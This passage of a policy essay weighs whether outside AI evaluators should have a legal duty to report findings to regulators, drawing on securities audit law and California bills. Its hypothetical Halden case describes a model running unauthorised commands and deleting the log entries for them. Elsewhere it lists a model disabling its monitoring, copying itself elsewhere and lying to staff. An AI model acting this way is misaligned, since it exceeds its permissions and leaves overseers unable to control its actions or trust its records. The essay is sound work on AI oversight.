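The contracts described earlier already let evaluators publish criticism, and METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed making independent reviews compulsory. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement with its main claims. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could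 otherwise publish freely, even about the developer's conduct during the review.

In the passages the committee quotes, the evaluator has no separate duty to alert the government. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to go beyond publication. In an essay that month, he compared AI models to aircraft and called for the power to block the release of models that failed safety tests.

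Publication informs customers, investors, rival developers and every government at once. Other researchers can check the reasoning, and no single agency can ignore the finding without others noticing. Contracts are also easier to revise than statutes as models and tests change.

California has so far kept outside evaluation voluntary. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will approve expert verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but not on the dangers they find. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 813*, would have asked private certifiers to explain how they would report societal risks their audits revealed. Under the companion act, AB 1405, auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 and give their reports to the company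 they audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked agreed procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. This is a serious objection to punishing an evaluator for a wrong judgment. But the same groups wanted auditors to keep companies' secrets "unless legally compelled to disclose", so their position is compatible with a reporting duty once standards exist.

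Publication works less well when a finding is urgent or secret, because a review may appear months after the event and the developer usually decides what counts as confidential. For most findings, a published review or a report by the developer is probably enough. A reporting duty on evaluators is most useful when a finding is serious, the developer disputes it, and the evaluator's contract forbids making it public.

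### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, although not all of them endorse every claim. The paper calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. Its eight recommendations do not include a duty for auditors to alert a regulator, but several would make such a duty easier to carry out.

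Brundage and colleagues think the board, the relevant executives and "in some cases" regulators should receive the full, unredacted report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it was fair, and an arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. The company could correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, and its objections would go on the record. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would have to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

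How much an auditor could report would depend on how deeply it had investigated. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, but only the lower two are practical now.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works for a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over several months | About $1 million or more |
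| 3 | Monitors the whole company for years; an oversight body sees unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Uses several audit teams and tamper-proof records to detect even determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor could not detect intentional concealment by the company. A duty to report would add little at that level, because the auditor would seldom have anything to report beyond what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

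They also want policymakers to set up a nonprofit body like the PCAOB to approve auditors, inspect their work and withdraw approval from those that do poor work. Government would give final approval to its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments might share the power to appoint them.

Auditors might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest but critical report. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The safe harbour would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers doing legitimate tests. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm. Developers could promise much of this protection by contract without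 waiting for legislation.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' fees must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still want to be hired again. The money could instead come from insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. They found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not choose one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. California's SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay the verifier at market rates, which is the arrangement they want to replace.

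### A possible duty, part by part

The table sets out one version of an evaluator's duty, inferred from the securities rules and the AI proposals. None of those sources proposes this version.

| Part | Evaluator's duty | Compared with the securities rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that an event on a published list may have occurred | Keeps section 10A's low threshold but does not require an illegal act |
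| Ladder | Head of safety, then a committee of independent directors, then the government | Keeps the route through the board |
| Deadline | Directors within 5 days of the first written warning and government within 15; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Replaces "as soon as practicable" with fixed limits |
| Recipient | A technical agency that can demand records | Needs an AI equivalent of the SEC's powers |
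| Secrecy | A confidential notice that leaves out hazardous methods | Combines section 10A's secrecy with the brevity of a noisy withdrawal |
| Protection | No liability for good-faith reports; the developer must explain an evaluator's departure | Extends section 10A's immunity and the Form 8-K rule |
| Penalty | Modest fines, or loss of the evaluator's licence | Adds regular inspections, which Part 205 lacks |
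| Duty to search | Checks of a random sample of records from ordinary work | Goes further than the questions AS 2405 relies on for indirect violations |

An illegal act triggers the duty in Section 10A, but a model that hides its actions may break no law. "Danger" would be a poor substitute trigger because its meaning is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing has no universally accepted criteria. There is also no agreement on how large a change in a model should prompt a new review, whereas financial auditors at least have accounting standards and long practice in judging what is material.

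A list of observable events would avoid part of this problem. It could include a model disabling or altering its monitoring, copying itself to a system where it was not allowed to run, or lying to staff about what it had done. General Motors adopted a similar remedy for settlements after its ignition-switch recall. But no list can include dangers that nobody foresaw, so the agency would have to update it often.

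A finding that contradicts the developer's published safety claims could also trigger a duty to report. Developers could avoid this trigger by claiming less, and Brundage and colleagues note that checking trivial claims has little value. It would be safer to use such contradictions as an additional trigger than as the only one.

Like SB 53, the duty would have to exclude most deception that an evaluator provokes in a test. It could cover a test result only if that result gave good reason to think the developer's safeguards would fail in ordinary use.

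Part 205's trigger would work particularly badly for AI evaluators, because it excludes evidence on which competent people could reasonably disagree. It would exclude nearly every disputed finding about why a model behaved as it did.

**Ladder and deadline.** The evaluator would report to the directors within five days, whether or not the head of safety agreed with her. Counting the period from the first written warning would prevent a delay like the seven weeks in the Tarrant Water example. It would also prevent a developer from delaying a report by never formally determining that there was a problem.

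Section 10A's exception for companies that correct the violation is worth keeping. But another developer's model may have the same fault, and Kolt and colleagues want developers to share risk information partly so that others can test for the same risks. Evaluators could therefore send the agency a short quarterly summary of the warnings that developers have resolved. The summaries would also show how often boards acted on warnings, which is unknown under section 10A.

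**Recipient.** According to Kolt and colleagues, an agency that receives such reports needs secure systems, technical skill, the power and resources to act, and enough independence to be impartial. Few agencies have all of these. Britain's testing institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI had substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. But CAISI works with developers by agreement, so it would need powers like the SEC's to investigate a disputed finding. Kolt and colleagues suggest that findings about computer attacks or biological weapons might go to specialist agencies instead.

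**Secrecy.** Unlike a report on a bribe, a report on how a model helped design a pathogen might help a reader do the same. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to list seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of sensitive material. Sending full findings to an agency would create another place from which they could leak.

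The first notice could therefore name only the model, the event and the nature of the disagreement, and the agency's staff could read the rest on the developer's premises. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and an evaluator's notice would need the same exemption. The drawback of this secrecy is that customers would not learn of a danger until the agency or the developer told them.

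**Protection.** An auditor who loses a client can look for another among thousands of listed companies, but an evaluator of the most advanced models can work with only a handful of developers, which participate largely by choice. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions for fear of losing access. Immunity from lawsuits would not remove that fear, because Halden could still let Okafor's contract expire.

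The comparison with auditors is weakest here. A duty to report could work well only if another law required large developers to have an evaluator at all times and to tell the agency why any evaluator left. Otherwise, developers could respond to the duty by giving evaluators less of the access they need to find problems. Evaluators' immunity should also be narrow. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would protect verifiers from claims for losses caused by any model they had audited, which might protect even careless verifiers.

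Section 10A's penalties would suit a large audit firm better than an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, so a fine of several million dollars could force either to close. A smaller fine or the loss of a licence might be enough to make evaluators comply if they expected the agency to impose it, as Schmolke and Utikal's experiment suggests. The oversight body would have to inspect evaluators' files regularly so that compliance doesn't go unchecked, as it has under Part 205.

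As with auditors, penalizing evaluators only for failing to report what they find would discourage them from looking for problems. The duty would therefore have to require a minimum search, such as reading a random sample of what the developer's models did in ordinary use. If the developer prevented the search, the evaluator would have to tell the agency.

### The deleted log entries at Halden

Halden has told the model to keep its log short. In one month the model ran 15 commands it had no permission to run and deleted the log entries for 12 of them. Okafor thinks the model is hiding what it did. Halden's engineers answer that such commands produce long entries, and that the model trims long entries of every kind.

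The dispute depends on how often the model deletes long entries about commands it was allowed to run. Suppose that before Okafor saw the 15 cases, she thought there was a one-in-ten chance of concealment, and that she expects a model hiding its actions to delete 80 per cent of long entries about forbidden commands. If the model deletes only 30 per cent of the harmless long entries, 12 deletions out of 15 are about 3,000 times more likely if it is concealing than if it is tidying, and the chance of concealment rises above 99 per cent. If the model deletes 60 per cent of the harmless long entries, the same result is only about four times more likely under concealment, and the chance rises to about 30 per cent.

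An auditor can often resolve this kind of doubt by asking for a document, but Okafor may have only a probability, which depends partly on a starting estimate that Halden could dispute. The draft duty would apply to her finding as follows.

On day 1 she warns Halden's head of safety in writing. An altered log is on the list of events, so she does not have to prove that the model intended to deceive anyone. Halden gives its explanation on day 3, and the independent directors receive both accounts in full on day 5. The oversight body then picks a second evaluator to count the harmless deletions. Halden cannot choose this evaluator, because it might pick one likely to agree. Part 205's colorable-defence clause has this weakness.

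If the second evaluator finds a rate of 60 per cent and considers tidying the more likely explanation, Okafor does not send an urgent notice. The warning still appears in her quarterly summary, so the agency will notice if the same thing happens at other developers. If the rate is 30 per cent and Halden does nothing, she must notify the agency by day 15. Her notice includes Halden's objections and leaves out details that would help someone else's model evade its monitors.

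Halden might instead lock the log so that the model cannot edit it. This would stop one method of concealment, but the model might find another. Unlike correcting false accounts, which removes the error, blocking one action may not change the tendency behind it. Halden's correction should therefore count only if Okafor retests the model and finds that it no longer tries to hide unauthorised actions. If she cannot finish retesting by day 15, the notice goes to the agency with a statement that a remedy is under way.

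If the duty to report fell only on Halden, the state would not learn of the disagreement as long as Halden sincerely believed its explanation. With a protected permission to report, Okafor might tell the state if she was willing to risk her access. If she relied on publication, she could report the disagreement in her next review, but Halden might remove the figures as confidential.

### False alarms and the agency that receives them

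Dangerous events are probably much rarer than suspicious ones, so even good evaluators would send many mistaken notices. Suppose evaluators investigate 1,000 suspicious findings a year, of which 20 are real dangers. They recognise 90 per cent of the real dangers and mistake 10 per cent of the harmless findings for dangers. If they report every finding they believe is dangerous, the agency receives 18 correct notices and 98 false ones.

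Suppose also that the agency has enough experts to examine 30 notices a year, picks them at random, and always reaches the right answer. The table compares immediate reporting with two ways of reducing false alarms. Under a stricter test, the team recognises only 60 per cent of the real dangers but mistakes only 1 per cent of the harmless findings for dangers. Under a second check, another equally accurate team must agree before a finding is reported, and its errors are independent of the first team's.

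| When evaluators report | Correct notices | False notices | Real dangers the agency examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as one team believes it | 18 | 98 | About 5 |
| Only if the finding passes a stricter test | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Only if a second team agrees | 16 | 10 | 16 |

With so little capacity, the agency would find more real dangers if it received fewer notices. The second check works best here, but it takes time, so it would be wrong to wait for it when lives are in immediate danger. It also helps less if both teams use similar methods. If the second team repeated half of the first team's false alarms, the agency would receive 49 false notices and examine only about 7 of the 16 real dangers.

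False alarms would also cost developers money, through delayed releases and staff time, and give them another reason to limit access. Confidential notices would reduce the damage. But the right threshold depends heavily on the agency's size. If it could examine all 116 notices, immediate reporting would reveal 18 real dangers, two more than the second check would, and would reveal them sooner. Legislators would therefore need to decide how many experts to fund before deciding how certain an evaluator must be.
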